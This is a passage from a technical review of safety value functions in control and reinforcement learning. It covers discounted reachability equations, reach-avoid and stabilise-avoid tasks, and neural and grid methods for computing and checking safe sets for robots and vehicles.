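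Akametalu and colleagues deal with this by using two contours. The set Z ≤ 0 lies inside the unsafe set. If the worst moment always comes within T steps, the set Z ≤ L(1 − γᵀ) contains the unsafe set. For the chain, T is 4 and L(1 − γᵀ) is 1.376, so the first state falls below this second threshold and triggers a warning. The drawbacks are that some recoverable states also trigger warnings, and that setting the second threshold requires knowing T.

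They tested this on a point that moves along a line, where the controller chooses the acceleration and must keep position and speed within limits. The exact safe set is known for this system. The two contours lay on either side of its boundary and were closer together when the discount was weaker. A computation that started from zero in every state ended within 0.0003 of one that started from the margins, as the theory predicts. Being able to choose the starting point also saves work, since the solution for one system can be the first guess for a similar one.

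### Letting later margins grow

El-Hajj and colleagues present their value function as the one from Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, but the sign of the exponent differs. El-Hajj and colleagues multiply a margin t seconds ahead by e^(−ct), with a positive rate c, which shrinks later margins, while Choi and colleagues multiply it by e^(ct), which enlarges them. Both factors are positive, so they preserve the sign of the margin, but the two functions otherwise behave very differently.

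Choi and colleagues wanted to combine reachability with control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety value may fall. Their value B(s) is the highest level at which an exponentially falling curve can start with the controller still able to keep the margin above it, whatever the disturbance does. The resulting equation lets B fall at a rate of up to cB. With c = 0, it reduces to the plain equation.

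Choi and colleagues prove that their equation has exactly one solution, and that the set where B is at least zero is the full safe set for the chosen horizon. Hand-designed barrier functions may require more force than the motors have, but inside the safe set of B, there is always an allowed action within the motors' limits. They compared their method with earlier ones on the point on a line and on a simple car that can only steer.

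Making margins grow over time preserves the clearance of safe states, because the smallest margin for a parked car, for example, is then the present one. But each backward step multiplies the next value by more than 1, so differences between guesses can grow, and the update is not a contraction. Choi and colleagues don't need a contraction, since they compute backwards from a known value at the end of a finite horizon. Over an infinite horizon, the value of a system stuck in failure would fall without limit. The table compares the variants on the chain and on a safe state whose margin is always 2.

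| Version | Chain start, γ = 0.9 | Chain start, γ = 0.99 | Margin 2 for ever | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain equation | −1 | −1 | 2 | no |
| Fisac and colleagues | +0.249 | −0.862 | 2 | yes |
| Akametalu and colleagues, L = 4 | +0.720 | −0.803 | 2 | yes |
| El-Hajj and colleagues, infinite horizon | −0.656 | −0.961 | 0 | yes |
| Choi and colleagues, 20 steps, growth of 1/γ per step | −8.225 | −1.223 | 2 | no |

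None of the contractions in the table gives both the right sign at every γ and a useful margin in safe states. The 2019 equation can give the wrong sign, but the error shrinks as γ rises, which may be why so much later work uses it.

### Looking further than one step

A one-step update passes information about a failure back one state at a time, and the estimate at each state can distort it. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a longer stretch of the recorded future in each update. The method estimates the worst margin that a given policy will reach, which may be lower than the best that any policy could achieve. It doesn't choose actions.

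For each update, the algorithm draws a random number of steps n. After each step it continues with probability λ, so the average n is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The target is the smallest margin recorded over those n steps. With probability δⁿ, where δ is a second number below 1, the target also includes the current estimate for the final state.

The update is a contraction because it ignores the estimate some of the time. Two guesses can differ only through the estimate at the end, so their gap shrinks on average by the factor (1 − λ)δ/(1 − λδ). With both λ and δ at 0.99, this factor is about 0.5, so each full round roughly halves the error. Chen and colleagues also prove that the solution approaches the plain safety value of the policy as λ approaches 1, with δ fixed. Like a γ closer to 1 in the 2019 equation, a λ closer to 1 improves accuracy, but it requires longer recordings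 instead of slowing convergence. On the doomed chain, the first state gets −0.997, compared with −0.862 from the 2019 equation at γ = 0.99. With λ = 0, the method reduces to the 2019 equation, with δ in place of γ.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained walking policies, then disturbed the robot in simulation and trained models to predict whether it would violate a safety condition. The condition covered balance on flat ground, balance on slopes and stairs, or both balance and collisions with moving obstacles. The comparison method used the 2019 equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. The table gives the rate of false safes, here the share of states judged safe among those from which the policy later failed. The last column is for a network trained directly on the worst margin in each complete recording.

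| Task | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.5 | 2019 equation | Complete recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.21% | 31.91% | 49.31% | 0.09% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.49% | 45.45% | 59.68% | 2.71% |
| Obstacles, simulated | 6.12% | 48.02% | 60.47% | 2.05% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.31% | 18.77% | 45.21% | 19.92% |
| Obstacles, real robot | 30.54% | 48.35% | 72.20% | 23.21% |

The simulated results are a large improvement, but they are probably better evidence about slow learning than about the discount itself. At γ = 0.99, an exact solution can account for events dozens of steps ahead. Chen and colleagues themselves blame the slow spread of information through one-step updates. The labels are also estimates, because they are based on the assumption that a robot that ends an episode safely stays safe.

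The false-safe rate does not count false alarms, so a method that always raised the alarm would score a perfect 0%. Chen and colleagues also report the average squared error of the predicted values, which would be high for such a method. In the simulated obstacle task, this error was 0.13 for λ = 0.99 and 0.18 for the 2019 equation, a much smaller difference than that between the false-safe rates of 6% and 60%. A value function can be nearly right on average and still have the wrong sign in most of the states that matter.

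In the hardware tests, the researchers pushed the real robot or threw balls at it, then applied the values learned in simulation to the recordings. On flat ground, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that long look-ahead relies on a predictable future, and that noise in the robot's sensing of its own motion makes the future hard to predict. Longer look-ahead did help with the thrown balls, which followed smooth paths and were tracked by motion capture. Even so, the network trained with λ = 0.99 missed almost a third of the states that led to failure in that task, and the one trained on complete recordings missed almost a quarter.

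### Task and safety in one equation

All of these versions leave the task to a separate policy. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. They use the discounted safety equation to judge the current policy, and let the result cap the value of the task. Without disturbances and chance, their equation for taking action a in state s is

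Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, ℓ(s) } + γ min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), S(s, a) },

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state and S is the discounted safety value of the current policy. If S is low, more reward cannot raise Q, so a large reward cannot buy a failure as it could in a plain sum.

With S held fixed, the update is a contraction. But S depends on the policy, which depends on Q, so a tiny change in Q can change which action looks best and make S jump. The combined update therefore need not be a contraction. To address this, Rao and colleagues update S much faster than Q. For systems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that learning then converges to the highest task reward available to a safe policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learned values are already close to values whose policy is safe, so it does not guarantee convergence from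 an arbitrary start.

The size of ℓ matters here too, because a cap that is too low would also cut off rewards that are safe to collect. The designer therefore multiplies ℓ by a constant K. The proof shows that K = (2 − γ)R / ((1 − γ)m) is large enough, where R is the largest reward per step and m is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies have in the safe set. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.1, this gives K = 1,010. As with a collision penalty, the designer must choose a number that depends on the reward. Rao and colleagues say that very large values can make training unstable, and that in practice designers tune K by hand to be as high as possible.

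They tested a neural version in 11 simulated movement tasks, with 1,500 test runs per task and an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. The average safety-violation score was at most 0.03 per run in any task. A conventional safety filter, which switches policies near the boundary, was about as safe in most tasks, though its average score reached 0.35 in one walking task. Both methods averaged zero in 7 of the 11 tasks. They differed mainly in performance. The combined method earned more reward than the filter in 10 tasks, including one hopping task where it earned 3,267 against the filter's 1,170.

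These results are encouraging for tasks where an engineer can write down a continuous margin and the controller knows the full state. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that real environments often don't meet these conditions, and that the safety guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the exact tables.

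## What changes when the system must also reach a goal?

A robot can usually stay safe by standing still forever, and it can often reach its goal more easily by ignoring the dangers on the way. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) therefore treat *safety*, the requirement that something bad never happens, together with *liveness*, the requirement that something good eventually does. In a *reach-avoid* problem, the controller must bring the system into a target set without letting it enter the failure set first.

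A target can also make failures easier to specify. With avoidance alone, the failure set must cover everything that could go wrong at any later time. If the target is a stop known to be safe, such as a lay-by for a car or a stable stance for a legged robot, the failure set only has to cover the way there. A well-chosen target also excludes some failures that nobody listed. Suppose a robot has to take a mug from a crowded cupboard, and the target requires every other dish to be in its old place. If the robot has pushed a bowl off the shelf, it has not reached the target, even if the engineer never considered that failure. This works only for failures whose effects remain when the robot finishes. A robot that hits someone and then completes the task has still reached the target, so the failure set must include contact with people.

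### Scoring an arrival

Let r now be the target margin, which is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. Suppose the system follows some policy and we stop the clock after t steps. The score is the target margin at that moment or the worst failure margin up to then, whichever is smaller. The reach-avoid value is the best score over all policies and all arrival times:

V(s) = max over policies and t of min{ r(s_t), ℓ(s_0), …, ℓ(s_t) }.

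V is positive exactly when some policy reaches the target without failing first. The set of such states is the *reach-avoid set*.

To get a one-step equation, compare stopping now with going on. Stopping now scores min{ r(s), ℓ(s) }. Going on scores at best min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }, because the present failure margin still counts. Both expressions contain ℓ(s), so the better of the two is

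V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }.

For example, a lay-by might lie between 10 and 20 metres in front of the wall, with target margin r = 5 − |d − 15|, where d is the distance to the wall. A car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second has r = −10. After one second of full braking, it is 12.5 metres from the wall and r is 2.5, the highest value any braking strength gives. So V = min{30, max{−10, 2.5}} = 2.5, and the car counts as a success, but its safety value is −10 because it hits the wall a second later.

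The target should have included a limit on speed. In other problems, it makes sense to drop the failure condition once the system reaches the target. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a car that must not enter an intersection until it has reached a point where crossing traffic can see it, after which it may enter.

If a fence stands between the car and the lay-by, the car may be able to stay safe by stopping before the fence, or reach the lay-by by driving through it, but it cannot do both. An engineer therefore can't compute the set of states from which the car can stay safe and the set from which it can reach the target separately, and assume that it can do both from every state in their overlap.

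### A discount that errs towards caution

The plain reach-avoid equation has the same weakness for learning as the plain safety equation, with the direction reversed. Take a broken-down car with r = −5 and ℓ = 10, which will never arrive. If the network's first estimate is 3, the equation gives min{10, max{−5, 3}} = 3 at every update, and the method goes on predicting an arrival. Hsu and colleagues repair this in the way that Fisac and colleagues had repaired the safety equation. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends now, and the score is that of stopping now:

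V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ r(s), ℓ(s) } + γ min{ ℓ(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }.

The update is a contraction by much the same argument as before, but discounting causes a different kind of error. For example, a system might have only one possible trajectory, with ℓ = 5 throughout and target margins of −4, −3, −2 and −1, then +1 forever. It reaches the target in four steps and never comes near failure. The last column discounts each margin by γ for every step of delay, as El-Hajj and colleagues do for a single margin.

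| Target margin r | Plain V | Hsu and colleagues, γ = 0.9 | Hsu and colleagues, γ = 0.99 | Margins discounted, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +1 | −0.249 | +0.862 | +0.656 |
| −3 | +1 | +0.168 | +0.911 | +0.729 |
| −2 | +1 | +0.520 | +0.950 | +0.810 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.800 | +0.980 | +0.900 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

At γ = 0.9 the first state scores −0.249, although the goal is reachable. Under the avoid-only equation, the chain that was bound to fail scored +0.249 and was wrongly classified as safe. The errors go in opposite directions because ending an episode early can leave out a later failure, which raises the avoid-only score, or a later arrival at the goal, which lowers the reach-avoid score.

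This holds in general because applying the discounted update to the plain value V gives (1 − γ) min{ r, ℓ } + γV. That is never above V, since V already accounts for the option of stopping now, and further updates keep it at or below V. So if an exact solution classifies a state as able to reach the goal safely, it can. Hsu and colleagues also prove that the reach-avoid set for a larger γ contains the sets for smaller γ, and that the sets approach the true one as γ approaches 1, under mild conditions.

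Discounting helps here, although it broke the safety filter's proof for avoidance. If a state outside the target has a discounted value of at least zero, the term (1 − γ) min{ r, ℓ } is negative, so the other term must exceed the state's value. This requires a next state with a higher value. If the controller always picks the best action, the value grows by a factor of more than 1/γ per step once it is positive. It cannot exceed the largest target margin, so the system must reach the target. Maximising the undiscounted value does not guarantee this. If a car can drive to the lay-by now or wait a second and then drive, both actions leave the undiscounted value unchanged, so a policy that maximises it may wait forever.

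Discounting the margins themselves avoids the false alarm in the table. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) proves that, in continuous time and against a worst-case opponent, this version gives exactly the right reach-avoid set at any discount. As with avoidance, though, this discount pushes distant outcomes too close to zero, so a network can't distinguish a distant arrival from staying safe but never arriving.

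### How often the learned values were wrong

Hsu and colleagues first tested their equation on a point that moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer left or right. It had to reach a box without touching three obstacles or leaving the field. When they solved the equation on a grid, the computed sets always lay inside the true set and grew towards it as γ rose. A neural network produced roughly the same sets, with some errors near the boundary.

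They then compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which received a reward of 1 in the target and a penalty in the failure set. With a penalty of 1, the ordinary method learned a decent policy, though its paths often ran close to the obstacles. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid method. In a second field with two thin obstacles, when episodes continued after a collision, the ordinary method succeeded only from starting points near the target. It did better when a collision ended the episode, but still hit the obstacles when it started in the central region below them.

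Hsu and colleagues conclude that a sum of rewards is only a proxy for the property the engineer wants, while the reach-avoid value encodes it exactly. The experiment supports this for episodes that continue after a collision, because the policy can then incur the penalty and still collect the reward on the far side. When a collision ends the episode, the policy that exactly maximizes the sum avoids the obstacles wherever it can. The remaining collisions must then come from the learning process, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that the abrupt change in value at an obstacle's edge is hard to propagate to the states below. The two methods also used different discount factors, 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for reach-avoid, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

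*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that, when the dynamics are random, the probability of arriving safely equals the value of an ordinary additive reward. In a simple case, the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, the episode ends at arrival or failure, and there is no discount. The expected total reward is then the probability of arriving safely. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a contraction whose fixed point is a lower bound on that probability, and looks for the minimum-cost policy that keeps the bound high enough.

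The other experiments measured how well the sign of the learned value predicted whether the learned policy would reach the goal safely. A false success is a state where the network predicted a safe arrival but the policy did not achieve one, and a false failure is a state where the network predicted failure but the policy arrived safely.

| System | State dimensions | False success | False failure |
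|---|---|---|---|
| Car with tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car with wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The cars drove at constant speed and had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The lander, a standard video-game benchmark, had to reach a rectangle above the moon's surface without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. False successes are the more common error in every row, although the exact discounted solution cannot produce them. With discount factors as close to 1 as those used here, discounting leaves little safety margin to offset the network's errors. Some false successes may also occur because the policy was poor, in states from which a better policy would have reached the goal.

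Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the network as an "untrusted oracle". Before the task policy acts, they simulate the learned reach-avoid policy from the state the action would lead to. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise the reach-avoid policy takes over. For the two cars, this reduced false successes to zero, with false failures of 4.8% and 2.5%. False successes are zero because the prediction is now the simulated outcome itself, so this result holds only as far as the simulator is accurate.

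This remedy is weaker when there is an opponent, because a simulated win against a learned opponent is weak evidence about the worst case. In the last experiment, one car (the attacker) tries to reach the target while an identical car (the defender) tries to catch it, and the simulation has to assume some behaviour for the defender. The researchers took starting states from which the attacker won against the learned defender, then tried 59,049 fixed sequences of defender moves from each, with a second round where the first left the outcome open. In 33% of these states, some sequence beat the attacker. The learned defender tended to chase the attacker immediately, while the successful sequences blocked the way to the target.

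### Staying after arrival

A reach-avoid value does not require the system to stay in the target, as the car that passed through the lay-by at 15 metres per second shows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds this requirement and solves the problem in two steps.

The first step is an avoidance problem inside the target. Leaving the target counts as a failure, so the margin is min{ r, ℓ }. The solution is the set of states from which the system can stay in the target forever. For the lay-by, these are the states from which the car can stop at least 10 metres before the wall. At the lay-by's entrance, 20 metres from the wall, the car's speed can be at most 10 metres per second. The second step is an ordinary reach-avoid problem with this set as the new target. The controller uses the second step's policy to reach the set, then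 switches to the first step's policy to stay in the original target. Chenevert and colleagues prove that, without training errors, this method finds every state from which the task is possible under the worst disturbance.

Chenevert and colleagues discount the margins in the first step, so the value is exactly zero in every state where the system can stay. A target margin of zero would not train the second policy to reach those states, so they replace it with the original r wherever the first value is zero. But a network rarely outputs exactly zero, and they report that errors in the first value grow in the second.

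Simulations tested the method on an air taxi that has to avoid a building and two other aircraft in wind, and on a tractor that must stay alongside a moving harvester. From 1,000 starting states that the method had classified as feasible, the taxi reached its target and stayed there in 93.0% of runs, and the tractor did so in 99.3%. Under a plain reach-avoid policy, the taxi and tractor entered their targets safely from the same states in 98.9% and 100% of runs, but entered and stayed in only 0% and 73.5%. The plain policy began to brake the tractor only in the middle of the target, while the new policy commanded braking before the tractor entered.

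Chenevert and colleagues chose both systems because few ways of entering the target let the system stay there, so the gap is probably close to the largest one could expect. They also checked their computed set against disturbances from the same training, so its accuracy of 95.8% for the taxi and 99.4% for the tractor is open to the same doubt as the learned defender.

*Stabilise-avoid* methods require the system to settle at the goal, not just reach it. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) illustrates the difference with a point on a line that has to reach position 1 with limited acceleration. The fastest controller passes through the position at speed, turns round and swings back and forth forever. A stabilising controller takes longer to get there but comes to rest. The two tasks are largely the same if the target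 contains only states where the system can rest, but for complicated dynamics those states may be unknown.

So and Fan give each state a running cost c, which is zero in the goal and positive elsewhere, and look for the policy with the lowest total cost among those that never fail. To do this they add one number to the state, a budget z for all future cost. The score of a policy is the smaller of its worst failure margin and the budget left at the end. Its one-step equation is

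V(s, z) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a), z − c(s)) }.

Training covers many budgets at once, and a search then finds the smallest budget for which V is not negative. The task objective is still a sum over time and safety is still a minimum over time, so good task performance cannot offset a failure. This method also handles tasks that involve more than reaching a goal. Rao and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to extend reach-avoid methods to tasks defined by a reward at every step.

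The table shows results for a simulated one-legged hopper with 12 state dimensions and an F-16 fighter jet with 17. The jet had to settle at low altitude inside a narrow corridor. "Settled" means the system was in the goal for the last 50 steps. The starting states were random, and failure may have been unavoidable from some of them, so 100% may not be achievable.

| Method | Hopper, safe | Hopper, settled | F-16, safe | F-16, settled |
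|---|---|---|---|---|
| So and Fan | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| No penalty for failure | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 67.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 3.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Penalty adjusted during training | 72.4% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |

Massiani and colleagues proved that once a penalty is large enough, increasing it further does no harm if training finds the exact optimum. Here a weight of 10 did worse than a weight of 1 on both measures, and So and Fan suspect that the larger costs made training unstable.

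Neither failure rate in this experiment comes with a guarantee. Li and colleagues offer a safety guarantee for systems small enough to compute exactly. Their method first finds a region inside the target that the controller can pull the system towards at an exponential rate, then solves the reach-avoid problem of getting to that region. The system stays out of the failure set for all time, even after it arrives. They demonstrated the method on a car with three state dimensions.

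### One equation for several tasks

A task may also allow more than one way to succeed. In their work on the five standard tasks, Hirsch and colleagues define a *generalised reach-avoid* task with a deadline. The system succeeds if it reaches the target before the deadline or is in a separate terminal set at the deadline, and in both cases it must avoid failure until then. All five standard tasks are special cases. For instance, plain avoidance has no target, and its terminal set includes every state outside the failure set.

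Computing a value for each way of succeeding and taking the larger one can give the wrong answer. Suppose a point starts at position −2. The controller can push it to the right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at a speed of up to 1. The controller succeeds if the point is between −1 and 1 at any time within four seconds, or if it is below 1 at the end. The disturbance can prevent the first outcome by always pushing left, which keeps the point out of the interval. It can prevent the second by always pushing right, which carries the point to 2 or beyond by the deadline. But it can't prevent both, because the point must pass through the interval to end at 1 or above, so the controller always achieves at least one of the two.

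The equation is the same as for reach-avoid, and the terminal set enters only through the values at the deadline. Tasks can therefore be chained. In a warehouse example, either robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or robot B must do so within 40, without a collision. The computation first finds the value for the last 20 seconds, when only A can still succeed. That value then serves as the terminal margin for the first 40 seconds, when either robot may arrive. In one simulation, B started too far away to arrive on time and stood in A's path, and the computed controls moved it aside. Chenevert and colleagues also chain tasks, but they switch tasks on arrival rather than at a fixed time.

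Hirsch and colleagues consider only tasks with a deadline and leave tasks without one to later work. The computation needed to find V grows steeply with the number of state dimensions, and their method does not reduce it.

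## How is the value function computed for large systems, and can it be checked?

When V has no simple formula, a computer has to approximate it. The classical method stores V on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about six state dimensions. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate V and must then check how far to trust them.

### What a grid costs

Take the car on a dry road, with distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. A grid with 100 points on each axis has 10,000 points, and the computer stores a value of V at each. It starts with V = ℓ and repeats four steps:

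1. Estimate the slopes of V at each point from the values at neighbouring points.
2. Use the slopes to find how fast V changes under the best control and the worst disturbance.
3. Multiply this rate by a short time step and add the result to V.
4. If the new value is higher than the old one, keep the old one.

The fourth step prevents a car that has gone through the wall from counting as safe again. For a car 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, V starts at 30. V doesn't yet depend on speed, so braking makes no difference and V falls at 20 per second. After a time step of 0.01 seconds it is 29.8. By then V equals d − 0.01v, so full braking slows the fall slightly, to 19.95 per second. Braking helps more with every repetition, and V eventually settles near −10.

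The time step must be short enough that information travels no more than one grid cell per step. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) limits that distance to three-quarters of a cell. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions therefore requires twice as many time steps as well as eight times as many cells.

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem called the *curse of dimensionality*. With 100 points on each axis, a grid has a million cells in three dimensions and 10¹² in six. At four bytes per value, these grids take up 4 megabytes and 4 terabytes. Three cars that must not collide, each described by two coordinates and a heading, need nine dimensions and 4 million terabytes. A computer a million times faster would handle only three more dimensions. Ganai and colleagues put the practical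 limit of grid methods at six dimensions.

Computing V on a grid has become fast within that limit. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing V before a mission and then look up its values during operation. A V computed in advance gives no guarantee once the wind or the obstacles change. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that can recompute V while the robot moves. On a workstation, it solves the two-aircraft game of 2005 in 9 milliseconds and a four-dimensional pursuit game in 16 milliseconds. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer built for robots, it solves the aircraft game 66 times a second.

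These speeds depend on coarse grids. The pursuit game had 31 points on each axis, and the aircraft game on the Jetson had 41. With 100 points on each axis, the pursuit game would have over 100 times as many cells. The closed-loop demonstration, in which six quadcopters responded to a wildfire in changing wind, was a simulation. The solver handles two to four dimensions, so it speeds up small problems but doesn't make larger ones possible.

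### Training a network on the equation

A neural network can represent V without a grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trains a network that takes a state and a time as input and outputs a value. Training picks states and times at random, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the discrepancy. This requires no precomputed values of V.

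The equation contains the slopes of V, which the computer obtains by differentiating the network. Bansal and Tomlin therefore built the network from sine functions, which represent slopes well. The computation required depends on how complicated the unsafe set is, not directly on the number of dimensions. They demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one in which vehicles share a narrow passage.

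A small discrepancy in the equation does not guarantee a small error in V. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) prove that, for avoidance without disturbances, a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be wrong, in which case it is always too high. Such a function may contain a false ridge. The slopes on both sides satisfy the equation, but the slope is undefined on the crest, where random samples practically never land. A real network also has ordinary approximation errors, so DeepReach's mistakes fall on both sides of the true boundary in Jang and Xiao's tests.

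### Learning from transitions and from an opponent

DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics, while reinforcement learning with the discounted safety equation needs only recorded transitions, for example from a simulator. Ganai and colleagues list results for systems with up to 112 state dimensions, including lidar readings, and for controllers that receive camera images.

Disturbances complicate this kind of learning because the algorithm has to find the worst one at every step. ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023, trains a second policy, the opponent, to choose it. The controller learns to raise V while the opponent learns to lower it. Training changes the value estimate, the controller and the opponent together, and each depends on the other two. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues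 (2026) blame this interdependence for unstable training and for errors that build up over long horizons. A learned opponent may also be too weak to represent the worst case, like the defender in the attacker-and-defender experiment.

Feng and colleagues assume that controls and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly and that each has a lower and an upper limit. In continuous time, the best control is then always at one of its limits. Their program simulates one step with each limit and compares V at the two resulting states. For the car at 50 metres and 20 metres per second, a second of coasting leads to a state where V is −10 and a second of full braking to one where V is 10, so the program chooses braking. This comparison replaces the slopes of V that DeepReach needs. The program then trains the controller and the opponent to imitate the chosen actions instead of training them against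 each other.

The method also works backwards through time. The first network learns V for the last stretch before the horizon, where the final values are known exactly. Training then freezes this network and uses its values as the final values for the preceding stretch. Before each freeze, the program corrects the network using simulated runs, with a larger penalty for wrongly labelling a state safe.

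The table shows three simulated comparisons. Its last column gives the share of failing states that a method wrongly counted as successes. In the passage, two vehicles must get past each other and a stranded car. The quadcopter has 13 state dimensions and must fly through a gate without exceeding its speed limits. The 80-dimensional system is a network with one uncontrolled member and 79 controlled ones. The reinforcement learning method was ISAACS for the quadcopter and the network, and an earlier reach-avoid method for the passage.

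| Method | Passage, safe arrivals | Quadcopter, states judged safe | Quadcopter, runs without failure | 80 dimensions, false successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach variant | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.5% | 67.7% | 0% | 25.6% |
| Feng and colleagues | 99.7% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 2.1% |

In the quadcopter tests, which are the most informative, ISAACS judged two-thirds of the states safe, but its controller didn't survive from any state tested. The new method's success rate was low, but gravity makes most random starting states unrecoverable. Two other controllers, which plan by simulating many possible actions, succeeded from only 0.3% and 2.1% of states.

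The 80-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks, because the system splits into small independent parts. That is also why Feng and colleagues knew the exact answer. The DeepReach variant did equally well on this system. The evidence for difficult, tightly coupled dynamics comes from the passage and the quadcopter, which have 10 and 13 dimensions.

The method also works with images. Feng and colleagues trained a value function for small racing cars on 20 simulated tracks. Its inputs were a 128-by-128-pixel top-down image of the track, the car's speed and a few other measurements. Used as a filter for a poorly tuned racing controller, it prevented every collision in 50 simulated trials on familiar tracks and 50 on unfamiliar ones. Without the filter, the controller collided in 56% and 48% of trials, respectively.

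They then adapted the network to a physical toy-sized car, which completed ten laps of a new track without a collision. The unfiltered controller collided three times in its first lap. The car relied on a motion-capture system to track its position and a laptop to do the computing, and its top speed was 1.5 metres per second. With finite time steps, the method is not guaranteed to converge to the exact solution, because the best action may lie between the control limits. Feng and colleagues name dexterous manipulation as a task that needs finer control.

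### Only nearby obstacles matter

A network trained for one arrangement of obstacles no longer applies once the obstacles move. Jang and Xiao train a single network for all arrangements, using the fact that distant obstacles cannot affect the next few seconds.

The method caps the margin at a constant δ, so that any clearance above δ counts as δ. This doesn't change which states are safe. A robot with top speed v covers at most vT in a horizon of T seconds, so an obstacle farther away than vT + δ stays more than δ away for the whole horizon and cannot affect the capped value. For a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second, a horizon of 2 seconds and a cap of half a metre, the network needs only the obstacles within 2.5 metres as input. It accepts up to six round obstacles. If there are more, the program replaces pairs with larger circles that cover both, which can make the result too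 cautious but never too optimistic.

They also train the network to learn a different function, W, that should satisfy two conditions. W must never be above the margin, and wherever W is at least zero, some action must keep it from falling. Every state with W at least zero is then safe, because continuing to take such actions keeps W at least zero, and the margin is never below W. Many functions satisfy both conditions, and on the safe set their highest possible values are those of V. Training therefore enlarges the set where W is at least zero and penalises violations of the second condition. The program searches for the worst violations and trains on them again.

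On a simple simulated car with three state dimensions, Jang and Xiao's method had no collisions and no detectable false safes in nine obstacle settings, and it recovered between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set. Each of the six rival methods had false safes or collisions in at least one setting. One rival took the minimum of exact values computed for each obstacle separately. It collided in 1.3% of runs in dead ends because, like the car between a wall and a lorry, a car there may be able to avoid each obstacle alone but not all of them together. Jang and Xiao's method had failures in three further settings with more than six obstacles in range.

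They also tested a ten-dimensional quadcopter among spherical obstacles. The exact V is not available for a system that large, so "recovered" refers to states from which at least one of about a thousand random control sequences avoided every obstacle. DeepReach was trained separately for each scene.

| Scene | Jang and Xiao, recovered | Jang and Xiao, collisions | DeepReach, recovered | DeepReach, collisions |
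|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 99.5% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 79.3% | 0.16% | 99.7% | 0.29% |
| Large room | 96.4% | 0.025% | 99.8% | 13.2% |

With many obstacles, the method excluded a fifth of the usable space because the merged spheres were often larger than any it was trained on. It still had fewer collisions. For the simple car, DeepReach needed 10 to 48 minutes of training per scene, while the new method prepared a scene in at most 10 milliseconds. Jang and Xiao don't claim a guarantee, because training only approximates the second condition. Their theory also doesn't cover disturbances or tasks with a goal.

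### Testing a learned V by random sampling

None of the networks in these experiments satisfies its equation exactly, so the proof that a safety filter works doesn't apply to them. One can still test a network's safe set by drawing N states from it at random, simulating the safety policy from each, and counting the k runs that fail. If a run doesn't fail, its starting state is safe in the model, at least up to the horizon. If a run does fail, a better policy might have kept the system safe from the same state, but counting that state as unsafe is cautious.

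Suppose no run fails, and let ε be the largest share of bad states we are willing to accept. If the true share were larger than ε, the probability of drawing N good states in a row would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. We choose N so that this probability is at most a small number β:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 3,684,118. If none of those runs fails, we can say that at least 99.999% of the set is safe. The probability of drawing a sample that misleads us about this is at most 10⁻¹⁶. The formula doesn't contain the number of state dimensions, so a system with 80 dimensions needs no more samples than one with three.

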